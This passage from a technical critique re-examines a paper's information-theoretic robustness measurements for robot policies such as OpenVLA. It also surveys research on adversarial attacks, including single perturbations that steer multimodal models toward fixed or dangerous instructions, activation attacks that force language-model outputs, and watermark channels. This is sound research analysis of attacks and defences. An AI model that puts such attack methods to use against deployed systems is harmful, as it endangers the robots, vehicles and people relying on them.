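The encoder-level ceiling has the same problem on a smaller scale. It is estimated from 200 frames, which can vary in at most 199 directions, but the feature vector has 2,176 entries. On Spatial, the features have a total variance of about 685, and the attack at 8/255 adds noise with a variance of 0.556 per direction. The formula gives 87 nats for the sample. Spreading the same total variance evenly over all 2,176 directions would give 488 nats. The value for the full set of images probably lies between these two, but 200 frames are too few to determine where.

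The calculation also assumes that the attack disturbs every direction of the features equally, which lowers the result. An attack that concentrates on a few features would leave the rest almost untouched. Suppose two directions each have a signal variance of 1 and share a total noise variance of 2. If the noise is split evenly, the formula gives 0.69 nats. If one direction gets 0.1 and the other 1.9, it gives 1.41 nats, because the quieter direction gains much more information than the noisier one loses.

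A more basic problem is that OpenVLA doesn't use these pooled features, which summarise the whole image in one vector of 2,176 entries. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the policy, the encoder turns the image into patch embeddings, one vector for each small square of the image, and a projector passes them to the language model as if they were words. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) gives the number as 256 patch embeddings per camera view. At 2,176 entries each, they hold 557,056 numbers per image, 256 times as many as the pooled vector.

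Average pooling can erase position information that a robot needs. Suppose an image has two patches, and a cup appears in the left or the right one with equal probability. The patch features are (1, 0) or (0, 1), which carry 0.693 nats about the cup's position. Their average is 0.5 in both cases, so it carries no information about the position.

The corollary for a fixed encoder requires the policy to depend on the image only through the features in the calculation. OpenVLA depends on the patch features, and the pooled vector is a function of them. By the data processing inequality,

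I(pooled clean; pooled attacked) ≤ I(patch clean; patch attacked).

An upper limit on the left side doesn't cap the right side, so the encoder-level ceilings of 39 to 227 nats wouldn't limit OpenVLA's robustness even if every number in the calculation were exact.

A lower limit for the pooled features does apply to the patch features. Tai used InfoNCE to estimate that the pooled features on Spatial retain at least 4.6 nats at 8/255, so the patch features should retain at least that much. The true value could be far higher, since the estimate is close to InfoNCE's cap of 4.85 nats.

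Tai also describes the encoder as frozen, but *OpenVLA* reports that the developers trained it along with the rest of the policy. They found this crucial for good performance, possibly because the pretrained encoders missed fine spatial detail. The corollary holds either way, because it only requires that the same encoder be used on clean and attacked images.

### Robustness scores that stay flat under stronger attacks

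Averaged over the suites, measured robustness was 1.24 nats at 2/255, 1.31 at 4/255, 1.29 at 8/255 and 1.30 at 16/255. The average distance between the clean and attacked actions grew from 0.72 to 0.92, which shows that the attack got stronger, so a useful robustness score should have fallen.

Tai ran the policy under attack in the simulator, with six episodes at each budget. On Spatial, the score even rose while the robot failed more often.

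| Budget | Measured robustness | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.26 nats | 5 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 1.35 nats | 4 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 1.37 nats | 2 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 1.46 nats | 0 of 6 |

Across these four budgets, the correlation between measured robustness and success is −0.95. A higher robustness score therefore doesn't indicate a safer robot in this data, though four points are too few to establish a general relationship.

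This may be partly because mutual information can stay high when errors are predictable. Sampling bias may also contribute, because all 48 scores were between 0.88 and 1.53 nats, well below the 2.6 nats that the histogram method can produce for statistically independent actions.

Unlike the histogram, MINE gave negative values in all 48 runs, and both MINE and KSG were still negative on a larger sample of 2,000 frames from Spatial at 8/255. In an appendix, Tai takes this to mean that the true value is near zero, but the main text treats the histogram's 0.88 to 1.53 nats as a positive signal that MINE missed. Neither interpretation fits the simulator results well. The policy succeeds in five of six episodes at 2/255, so it probably still acts much as it would without the attack, which would require more than zero nats. The histogram's estimate also shouldn't be higher at 16/255, where the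 policy always fails, than at 2/255.

The Square Attack gave scores of 1.30 to 1.97 nats at 8/255, somewhat higher than PGD's. Tai links this to a larger change in the actions, but the reported change was smaller, at 0.40 to 0.58. The simplest explanation is that the attack did less damage because it used no gradients and was limited to 200 tries per frame.

The capability scores are also uncertain. The histogram estimates are 2.68 nats for LIBERO-10, 6.85 for Object, 7.54 for Spatial and 9.04 for Goal. On the same data, MINE gives between 0.02 and 0.38 nats, and KSG is negative for every suite. MINE also ranks Object lowest, while the histogram ranks LIBERO-10 lowest. MINE seems to detect some real dependence on the task, since the version trained for Spatial scored −0.05 nats on Goal, while the version trained for Goal scored 0.38.

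### What happened under four defences

Tai also compared the ordinary policy with four defended ones. Three of the defences filter the attacked image before the encoder sees it: JPEG compression at quality 50, a slight blur, and a reduction of each colour to eight levels. The fourth is adversarial fine-tuning, which retrained a small set of added weights in the last four layers of the language model on attacked frames. These are the results for Spatial at 8/255:

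| Defence | Encoder-level ceiling | Measured robustness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.1 nats | 1.37 nats |
| JPEG compression | 155.6 nats | 1.26 nats |
| blur | 121.6 nats | 1.22 nats |
| eight colour levels | 101.4 nats | 1.25 nats |
| adversarial fine-tuning | 86.5 nats | 0.16 nats |

None of the four raised measured robustness at this budget. JPEG compression did slightly better at 2/255, where the score rose from 1.26 to 1.36 nats. (Tai gives this gain as 0.4 nats in the text, but the table of results implies 0.1.)

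JPEG compression raised the ceiling because it smoothed away much of the perturbation. The noise variance in the features fell from 0.556 to 0.161, and the Gaussian formula gives more information when there is less noise. Tai explains the increase by saying that an ideal attacker could use a less noisy channel at a higher rate, which again confuses retained information with control capacity. A higher ceiling means more of the clean image may survive the attack, which, if anything, helps the defender.

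Tai infers from the theorem that adversarial fine-tuning raises robustness and lowers capability. The result here contradicts that trade-off, because measured robustness fell by 88%. Reported capability stayed at 7.54 nats, but all five policies have this same figure, and retraining is unlikely to have left the score unchanged to two decimal places.

A low score may mean only that the policy varies its actions less, not that fine-tuning made it fragile. Another possibility is that the training damaged the policy. At the end of training, the loss was 3.8 on clean frames and 4.0 on attacked ones. If these are averages per action token, the policy was about as uncertain on clean frames as if it were choosing at random among 45 of the 256 bins. Success rates for the defended policies would show which explanation is right, but Tai reports none.

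Tai proposes using changes in the ceiling to find out where a defence acts. By the ceiling's definition, filters move it because they change what the encoder receives, whereas fine-tuning the language model leaves the encoder unchanged. With the same images, fine-tuning can therefore move the ceiling only if attacks on the retrained policy use different perturbations.

Even so, the size of the shift doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of defence. In 8 of the 36 tests of filters on Spatial, Object and Goal, the filter moved the ceiling by no more than 8.7%, the largest shift from fine-tuning, though Tai calls fine-tuning well separated from every filter. On Spatial at 2/255, for example, the blur moved the ceiling by 4.5% and fine-tuning by 6.2%. The ranking of the filters was more consistent. In 11 of 12 combinations of suite and budget, JPEG compression raised the ceiling most, followed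 by the blur and then the reduction in colours. This ranking reflects how much each filter reduces the noise variance of the features, which an engineer could measure directly.

A quick version of the test, meant as an audit before deployment, uses random perturbations instead of an attack and takes about five minutes. Random noise usually disturbs features much less than an attack does, so the ceiling will tend to be higher. An engineer can learn little from it about how well the features hold up against an attack.

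### Slack and task success

A large slack would be a useful warning sign if robots with more slack failed more often. Tai reports a correlation of −0.84 between encoder-level slack and success in the simulator, based on eight groups of six episodes.

| Suite | Slack, clean | Success, clean | Slack, 8/255 | Success, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 17.9 nats | 6 of 6 | 105.0 nats | 2 of 6 |
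| Object | 17.0 nats | 3 of 6 | 77.9 nats | 0 of 6 |
| Goal | 16.1 nats | 5 of 6 | 96.1 nats | 2 of 6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 22.6 nats | 5 of 6 | 138.1 nats | 0 of 6 |

For Spatial the expert's entropy is 26.77 nats, capability is 7.54 and robustness at 8/255 is 1.37. Without any retained information, the slack would be

26.77 − 7.54 − 1.37 = 17.86,

which is the slack reported for clean images, so Tai must have set the retained information to zero. The same subtraction gives 16.97, 16.11 and 22.55 nats for the other suites, and these match the table too. It also uses a robustness score measured under attack, although these episodes had no attack.

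An unaltered image retains all of its information, so zero is the wrong value. The ceilings rise as the budget shrinks. On Spatial, they rise from 58 nats at 16/255 to 188 nats at 2/255.

The error determines the sign of the correlation. If we replace only the zeros, using each suite's ceiling at 2/255 (still too low for clean images), the correlation changes from −0.84 to +0.84. The clean slacks become 173 to 250 nats, all higher than the attacked ones.

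The original correlation between slack and success mostly reflects whether there was an attack. A variable that is 0 for clean episodes and 1 for attacked ones has a correlation of −0.87 with success, slightly stronger than slack's. Tai's permutation test (p = 0.007) can't distinguish an effect of slack from an effect of the attack. Within the four attacked groups, the correlation between slack and success is only about −0.17.

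The four budgets on Spatial avoid the problem because each involves a real attack. As the budget grew from 2/255 to 16/255, slack fell from 206 to 76 nats and success fell from 5 of 6 episodes to none, a correlation that Tai gives as +0.96. A stronger attack leaves less information and causes more failures, so slack and success fall together. They do so across all the data once the clean images have a sensible value, so there is no need for Tai's proposal that slack means something different within a series of budgets than between clean and attacked images. But more slack then goes with better performance, so high slack is not a warning of failure.

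Six episodes per group are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A policy with a true success rate of 61% would succeed in all six episodes 5% of the time. The episodes covered only three of the ten tasks in each suite, with two starting positions per task.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) used a larger sample of 500 episodes per suite. Without an attack, OpenVLA succeeded in 84.7% of episodes on Spatial, 88.4% on Object, 79.2% on Goal and 53.7% on the suite of longer tasks, an average of 76.5%. A policy that succeeds 88.4% of the time has only about a 2% chance of succeeding in three or fewer of six episodes, which was Tai's result on clean Object tasks. Tai's three tasks may be unusually hard, or the test set-up may differ.

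Tai cites the same paper for the claim that PGD at 16/255 cuts OpenVLA's success on LIBERO from over 95% to under 5%. The paper contains no such result. Wang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA with a small, brightly coloured patch in the camera's view. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount but leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so its strength can't be expressed on the scale of 2/255 to 16/255. OpenVLA's success rate without the attack was also well below 95%.

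OpenVLA is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The strongest patches made it fail in every episode of all four suites, whereas random-noise patches raised the average failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%. For PGD with a pixel budget, the only evidence in these two papers is Tai's small test, in which a budget of 16/255 reduced success on Spatial from six of six episodes to none.

### OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA

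Tai extended the measurements to two policies with continuous actions. OpenVLA-OFT, which Kim and colleagues developed, replaces OpenVLA's action tokens with a small network that outputs real numbers. It predicts eight movements at once. In this test, it received images from two cameras and the position of the arm. SmolVLA has 500 million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion, and gradually transforms random noise into a sequence of 50 movements.

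For these policies Tai checked a different inequality, that robustness doesn't exceed capability, and redefined capability as the entropy of the policy's own clean actions, so the definition no longer involves the expert. The inequality held in all 144 runs, including the 48 on OpenVLA. Tai presents this in one caption as support for the main theorem, but acknowledges in the text that the inequality is a separate and more elementary fact, namely that a variable can't share more information with another than it contains.

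The estimates would satisfy this inequality for any 200 pairs of numbers. The robustness score uses 16 bins per coordinate, and the entropy uses 256. As long as each of the 16 bins combines 16 of the smaller ones, the information in the coarse histogram can't exceed the coarse entropy, which can't exceed the fine entropy. The corrections for sample size preserve this order.

| Policy | Entropy of clean actions | Measured robustness, all budgets |
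|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.54 nats | 0.88–1.53 nats |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 18.1–21.3 nats | 1.70–2.87 nats |
| SmolVLA | 18.3–21.5 nats | 1.62–2.45 nats |

The entropy for OpenVLA looks like a mistake. It is 7.54 nats in every suite, seed and budget, although the suites use separately fine-tuned policies and different frames. It also equals the earlier capability score on Spatial, which came from 5,000 frames and measured agreement with the expert. On Goal, that earlier score is 9.04 nats, which is impossible if the policy's actions have an entropy of 7.54 nats, because mutual information can't exceed entropy. Entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low, which could explain a gap on Goal but not the same value everywhere. Tai may have reused one number for all of these entries.

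The higher robustness of the continuous policies could come from the histogram's upward bias, which grows as actions spread over more bins. These policies spread their actions more widely. Only two of the 32 averages for OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA exceed the 2.6 nats that the histogram can give for evenly spread actions that share no information.

To compare different kinds of policy, Tai suggests dividing robustness by the entropy of the clean actions. On Spatial at 8/255, this ratio is 18% for OpenVLA and 10% for each of the other two, so OpenVLA ranks as the most robust, although it is the least robust by the undivided scores. The number of bins also affects the comparison, because a finer grid raises entropy more for a policy with continuous actions than for one that repeats a few discrete actions.

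Tai argues that the differences in entropy don't reflect the quality of the policies, since their success rates on LIBERO are comparable. But Kim and colleagues found a large gap without attacks, with average success rates of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 76.5% for the fine-tuned OpenVLA. A fair ranking of the three policies would need their success rates under the same perturbation budget, and Tai ran attacked episodes only with OpenVLA.

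## How much control attacks and hidden messages show to be available

Tai's ceilings concern how much of the clean image survives an attack, whereas successful attacks give lower bounds on control capacity, C(x). For a network without internal noise, C(x) is the logarithm of the number of reachable outputs, so forcing n different outputs on the same image proves that C(x) is at least ln n. A single forced error, counted together with the clean output, gives a lower bound of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and each further distinct output raises it.

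Failed attacks set no upper limit on C(x), but attacks that succeed only some of the time still set a lower limit. If the attacker picks targets at random, the full form of Fano's inequality gives that limit. With ten targets and a 90% success rate, C(x) is at least 1.76 nats, compared with 2.30 nats if the attacker never misses.

### One perturbation for many images

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, looked for single perturbations that make a ResNet-50 assign each of many images to its own randomly chosen class, out of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At a resolution of 224 × 224, one perturbation could send every image in a batch of about 160 to its target, or 160 × ln 1,000 ≈ 1,105 nats. Larger batches gave more successes in total but also some failures, probably because the successes came from the easier images. The number of images one perturbation could redirect also grew with resolution,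 and Fort judged by eye that it grew roughly as the logarithm of image width.

The figure of 1,105 nats assumes that the attacker can produce any assignment of classes to the 160 images. Nobody can try all 10⁴⁸⁰ assignments, but an experimenter can draw one at random and test whether the attack produces it. If fewer than 5% of the assignments were reachable, this test would succeed less than 5% of the time. One success is therefore good evidence that at least 5% are reachable, and since ln 0.05 is −3.0, this lowers the figure only to 1,102 nats. The rule that N samples can certify only about ln N nats doesn't apply here, because it covers unknown distributions, and the experimenter knows how the targets were drawn.

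These nats measure control over a list of 160 outputs. On any one image, an attacker can have at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of control over a network with 1,000 classes. Fort's result implies that the attacker comes very close to this ceiling, since 1,102 nats over 160 images is an average of 6.89 nats each. However, Fort notes that the largest change to a pixel was well above the usual 8/255, although it shrank as resolution rose.

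The relevant figure for an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for every image is 6.9 nats. The joint figure applies when the attacker must choose one perturbation in advance and leave it in place, like a mark on a camera lens. This fixed perturbation works as a lookup table that gives each image its own wrong answer.

How much control one perturbation has over a set of images depends on how different the images are. Fort made 64 copies of one image, added random noise to each, and looked for a single perturbation that would send them to 64 different classes. This failed when the copies were nearly identical. They behaved like 64 unrelated images only when the noise was strong enough to destroy the network's original prediction. A robot's camera records many nearly identical frames in a row, so a fixed perturbation would have much less joint control over them than over the same number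 of unrelated images.

Even a fixed pattern gives some control over a single image if the attacker can adjust its strength. Fort found a pattern that changed the classification of a container ship photograph to ten different classes when added at one to ten times its basic strength. Including the original class, there are eleven possible outputs, so adjusting the strength alone provides ln 11 = 2.40 nats.

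Fort also estimates how many separate class regions surround each image. In the paper's toy model, a perturbation lands in a random class on every image, so hitting n targets among K classes requires about Kⁿ regions, a number with hundreds of digits. The attacks could succeed with far fewer. Suppose each of the 160 images is assigned a different pixel, and the network classifies inputs near that image by which of 1,000 narrow intervals the pixel's value falls in, one for each class. A single perturbation can then set all 160 classes independently, although each image has only 1,000 regions around it. The 1,105-nat figure doesn't depend on the toy model, because it comes from counting outputs rather than regions.

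The number of images that one perturbation can control depends on the network. Averaging the outputs of up to ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10 reduced this number. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels was easier to control than one trained on the correct labels. In each comparison, the attacker had the same freedom to change the pixels.

### Steering a multimodal model by what the image shows

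Fort's perturbations were fitted to particular images. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Semantic Router* whether one perturbation can also steer a model's answers about images that were not used to construct it. They used LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, three models that answer questions about images. The perturbation had to make the model give one fixed answer for pictures from one category, such as trucks, and a different fixed answer for another, such as mountains. It was confined to a frame 6 pixels wide or to four corner patches of 20 × 20 pixels, but it could change those pixels by any amount, so there is no ε to compare with 8/255.

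The table gives the results for Qwen with the frame, on new images and with one-word answers. The last column is an estimate from Fano's inequality. It assumes that each answer could have been any of 1,000 words with the same success rate.

| Categories | Success rate | Categories steered, on average | Estimated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 1.9 | 12 nats |
| 3 | 77% | 2.3 | 14 nats |
| 4 | 61% | 2.4 | 14 nats |
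| 5 | 66% | 3.3 | 20 nats |
| 6 | 53% | 3.2 | 18 nats |
| 8 | 26% | 2.1 | 10 nats |
| 9 | 31% | 2.8 | 14 nats |

The success rate falls as categories are added, but the total amount of control stays between 10 and 20 nats. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited number of pixels, which they say creates an information bottleneck.

Storage can't be the limit, though, because the colour values of the frame's 7,056 pixels can hold about 117,000 nats. Even the 1,600 pixels in the corner patches can hold about 27,000 nats.

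Part of the decline probably occurs because the search fails to find perturbations that exist. With corner patches on LLaVA, success was 61% for six categories and 0% for eight. If the categories are comparable, the perturbation for six categories would still steer 61% of the images in six of the eight, so at least 46% was possible overall. Similarly, Qwen's 66% for five categories implies that at least 37% was possible for nine, but the search achieved only 31%.

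Area matters, although less simply than the bottleneck explanation suggests. At eight categories, larger corner patches raised success on every model:

| Corner patch | LLaVA | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| 30 × 30 | 37% | 33% | 54% |
| 40 × 40 | 51% | 58% | 69% |

But the 20 × 20 patches also did better than a 4-pixel-wide frame on all three models at two, four and six categories, although the frame covers about three times as many pixels. The position and shape of the changed area must matter as well as its size.

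Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on this kind of attack. The same perturbation δ leaves the difference between two images unchanged. If the encoder never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, then

‖φ(x₁ + δ) − φ(x₂ + δ)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖.

An encoder can't map two nearly identical images to features that are far apart, which fits Fort's failure with noisy copies. The limit is hard to use because L can be very large for a real encoder.

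The attack could separate fairly similar images. It succeeded on 62% of new frames from driving videos, where each video had five situations and each situation was assigned a dangerous instruction. On videos from robot arms, with two situations each, it succeeded on 72%. Li and colleagues asked general models to describe the image, so the test measures control over text, not over a vehicle or robot. The wording of the request also mattered. With questions not used to construct the perturbation, the success rate was 84% on Qwen and InternVL but 14% on LLaVA.

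### The extra cost of choosing the class

Most attacks aim only to cause some error, which demonstrates 0.693 nats of control. To demonstrate more, the attacker has to reach chosen outputs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how much more an image must be changed to do this. They prepared three sets of images at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, varying the number of pixels but not the content, and trained separate networks for each resolution. They then found the mean squared change per colour value needed to move 90% of images to any wrong class, and the change needed to move 90% to a chosen class.

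The table shows the second figure divided by the first, for the network that was hardest to attack at each resolution.

| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Hardest class, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegetable seeds, 15 classes | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 3.15 |
| food, 30 classes | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 | 4.41 |
| AI-generated images, 10 sources | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 | 6.48 |

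Squaring the pixel changes exaggerates how much more an attack must alter an image to produce a chosen class than to produce any error. At 400 × 400 pixels, the typical change was 1.5 to 2.0 times as large for a chosen class, and 2.5 times as large for the hardest class of AI-generated images. The changes were still small. The typical change for the hardest food class was about 4/255, although individual pixels could change by more.

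The cost ratio fell with resolution for seeds and food, but for AI-generated images it ended higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that such small perturbations make the ratio numerically unstable. A change of network may also contribute. The hardest network to attack at 400 × 400 was of a different type from the hardest at lower resolutions, and it shrinks every image to 224 × 224 before processing it.

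The paper also proves that the extra cost vanishes as the number of colour values, n, goes to infinity. If γ is the mean squared change needed for any error and V is the smallest share of the input space that the network gives to any class, a chosen class needs at most

γ·(1 + 2√(ln(1/V)/(π·n·γ)))².

The bracket approaches 1 only if n·γ keeps growing. In the experiments γ shrank as n rose, so n·γ grew slowly. For the AI-generated images it rose from 0.87 to 1.57, and at 1.57 the formula still allows a ratio of at least 5.6. The theorem also assumes that each class spreads over the input space with a bounded density. The researchers' measurements contradict this, because the volume each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. The measured ratios are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

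They also give a lower limit on control capacity for individual images. If the attacker can move 90% of images to every class in turn, the average of C(x) is at least about 90% of the output-alphabet ceiling, which is 2.4 of 2.7 nats for the seeds and 3.1 of 3.4 nats for the food. These attackers can choose the predicted class almost freely with perturbations that are hard to see.

### Control through a language model's activations

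An attack on an image classifier can demonstrate only limited control, because the classifier has few classes to choose from. Attacks on language models can demonstrate far more, because each additional word multiplies the number of possible outputs. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how control over a language model grows with the attacker's freedom. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of numbers, called its activations. Fort's attacker altered the activations of the first few tokens to try to make the model continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens.

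The longest sequence that the attacker could force about half the time grew in proportion to the number of altered vectors. In Pythia-1.4B, an openly released model, the attacker could control about 128 output tokens per altered vector. A vector holds 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so 128 tokens take about 2,000 bits. The attacker needed about 16 input bits for each output bit.

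| Models | Parameters | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five sizes | 70 million to 2.8 billion | 15 to 25 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 29 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 27 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 49 |

For Pythia-1.4B, 2,000 output bits are about 1,390 nats of control over the continuation of a single text, which is more than the total for Fort's 160 images.

The ratio is inexact because it counts all 16 bits of every number, but the model may not respond to the smallest differences, and the attacker could make changes of any size. In the 70-million-parameter model, Fort had to replace about eight whole input tokens to control one output token, or eight input bits per output bit. Altering the tokens' vectors in the same model took 22 input bits per output bit, which suggests that many of the counted bits have little effect.

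Fort argues that adversarial examples arise because the input has far more dimensions than the output. The image experiments fit this proportional law poorly. Doubling an image's width and height gives the attacker four times as many colour values, but the number of controllable images appeared to grow only with the logarithm of the width. At 8 bits per colour value, the attack on 160 images used about 755 input bits per output bit, far more than any of the language models required.

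Some robot policies have a similar structure. OpenVLA, for example, passes its image features to a language model as vectors and reads seven action tokens from the output. In the smallest Pythia model, one altered vector could control 24 tokens. But an attacker who changes pixels can't set OpenVLA's vectors freely, because the encoder determines which vectors are reachable within the pixel budget. Fort's ratio doesn't measure this step from pixels to vectors.

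### Watermarks as messages that the receiver wants to read

Image watermarking uses the same kind of perturbation for a cooperative purpose. An encoder network adds a faint pattern that carries a message, such as the identity of the service that generated the image, and a decoder network reads it back. According to *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026), current systems follow the approach of HiDDeN, a 2018 system that trained the two networks together. The training includes distortions such as compression and cropping so that the message survives ordinary handling.

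Gesny and Giboulot model the path from encoder to decoder as a set of parallel Gaussian channels. Each channel carries one element of the coded message as either +ρ or −ρ, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and delivers the sum to the decoder, which reads only its sign. The noise reverses the sign with probability q = Φ(−ρ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian variable. This makes each element a line that flips bits, with a capacity in bits of

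1 − h₂(q),

where h₂ is the entropy of a two-way choice measured in bits. (The published formula leaves out the "1 −", but the paper's figures include it.) With ρ/σ = 2.21, the sign is wrong 1.4% of the time and the capacity is 0.90 bits.

The following capacities, in bits per element, come from the error rates the researchers measured on 10,000 images. The model's predictions were mostly within 0.1 of them.

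| System | Unaltered | JPEG, quality 50 | Contrast doubled | Cropped | Rotated 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| VideoSeal | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| TrustMark | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

PixelSeal sends 256 elements, so it can carry at most 256 bits, or 177 nats. Gesny and Giboulot found that the decoders in such systems leave many directions of their internal vectors unused. They trained a new system that uses all of these directions, with nearly the same network architecture, and it carried up to 656 bits, or 455 nats. They compared the systems at a fixed watermark strength, which changes a typical colour value by about 1/255. The 256-bit limit therefore came from the design of the earlier systems, and the true limit may be higher than 656 bits.

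Reaching capacity also requires the sender to protect the message with an error-correcting code. PixelSeal reads 99.7% of message elements correctly, but at that rate a 256-element message has a 54% chance of containing at least one error. Watermark designers can add redundancy and train the decoder to use it.

Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, tested much larger messages, from 64 to 16,384 bits (44 to 11,357 nats). These are the sizes of the embedded messages, and less information arrives whenever the decoder makes errors. The systems they study divide the image into a grid of blocks, each carrying one element of the message. In a 1,024 × 1,024 image with one bit per block, the blocks are 128 pixels wide for a 64-bit message but only 8 pixels wide for a 16,384-bit message. With 8-pixel blocks, shifting the image by 8 pixels would make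 the decoder read every element from the neighbouring block.

Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that the limits on robustness depend on the type of distortion, not the size of the message. Cropping and similar changes misalign the grid, and video compression removes fine detail in a way that depends on the image. Training the decoder on compressed video made it worse at reading messages, even at the compression settings used in training, and the range of usable watermark strengths narrowed. They argue that training the decoder further can't remove these limits, because the damage occurs before the image reaches the decoder.

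### Why a readable message may have no effect on a policy

The watermark experiments measure how much information a perturbation can carry to a receiver trained to read it. A robot policy is trained to respond to the scene and the instruction. An attacker who adds a 455-nat watermark gains no control over a policy that ignores it, even though a suitable decoder could read the whole message from the same pixels. The faint stripe likewise had no effect on the network that reported only the scene.

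Watermark capacity limits an attacker's control over the policy only if something disturbs the image between them. By the data processing inequality, the policy's action can't reveal more about the perturbation than the disturbed image does. Any such limit would depend on the largest message that could get through, but a working watermark proves only that a message of a certain size does. This sets a minimum for the upper limit on control, so it can't show whether control is large or small.

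A hidden message that survives a disturbance can show that the disturbance blocks too little information to protect a model. A PixelSeal watermark still carries about 225 bits, or 156 nats, after JPEG compression at quality 50, while OpenVLA's action can express at most 38.8 nats. The comparison is only rough, because the watermarked images have 64 times as many pixels as OpenVLA's camera frames in Tai's tests. But if a smaller frame also lets through more than 38.8 nats after compression, the amount of information that survives doesn't restrict the attacker's choice of action. Any protection must then come from how the policy responds to the changes that remain.

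Attacks on the policy itself give direct evidence of control. The coloured patches that made OpenVLA fail in every episode show that an attacker can change its actions, which proves 0.693 nats of control for at least some frames. Failure alone doesn't show how many different actions the attacker could have selected. To prove 3 nats, researchers would have to force 21 different actions on the same frame, and to prove the full 38.8 they would need about 7 × 10¹⁶. They could estimate the larger figure by choosing target actions at random, as Fort did with classes, and recording how often the robot performs exactly the chosen action.
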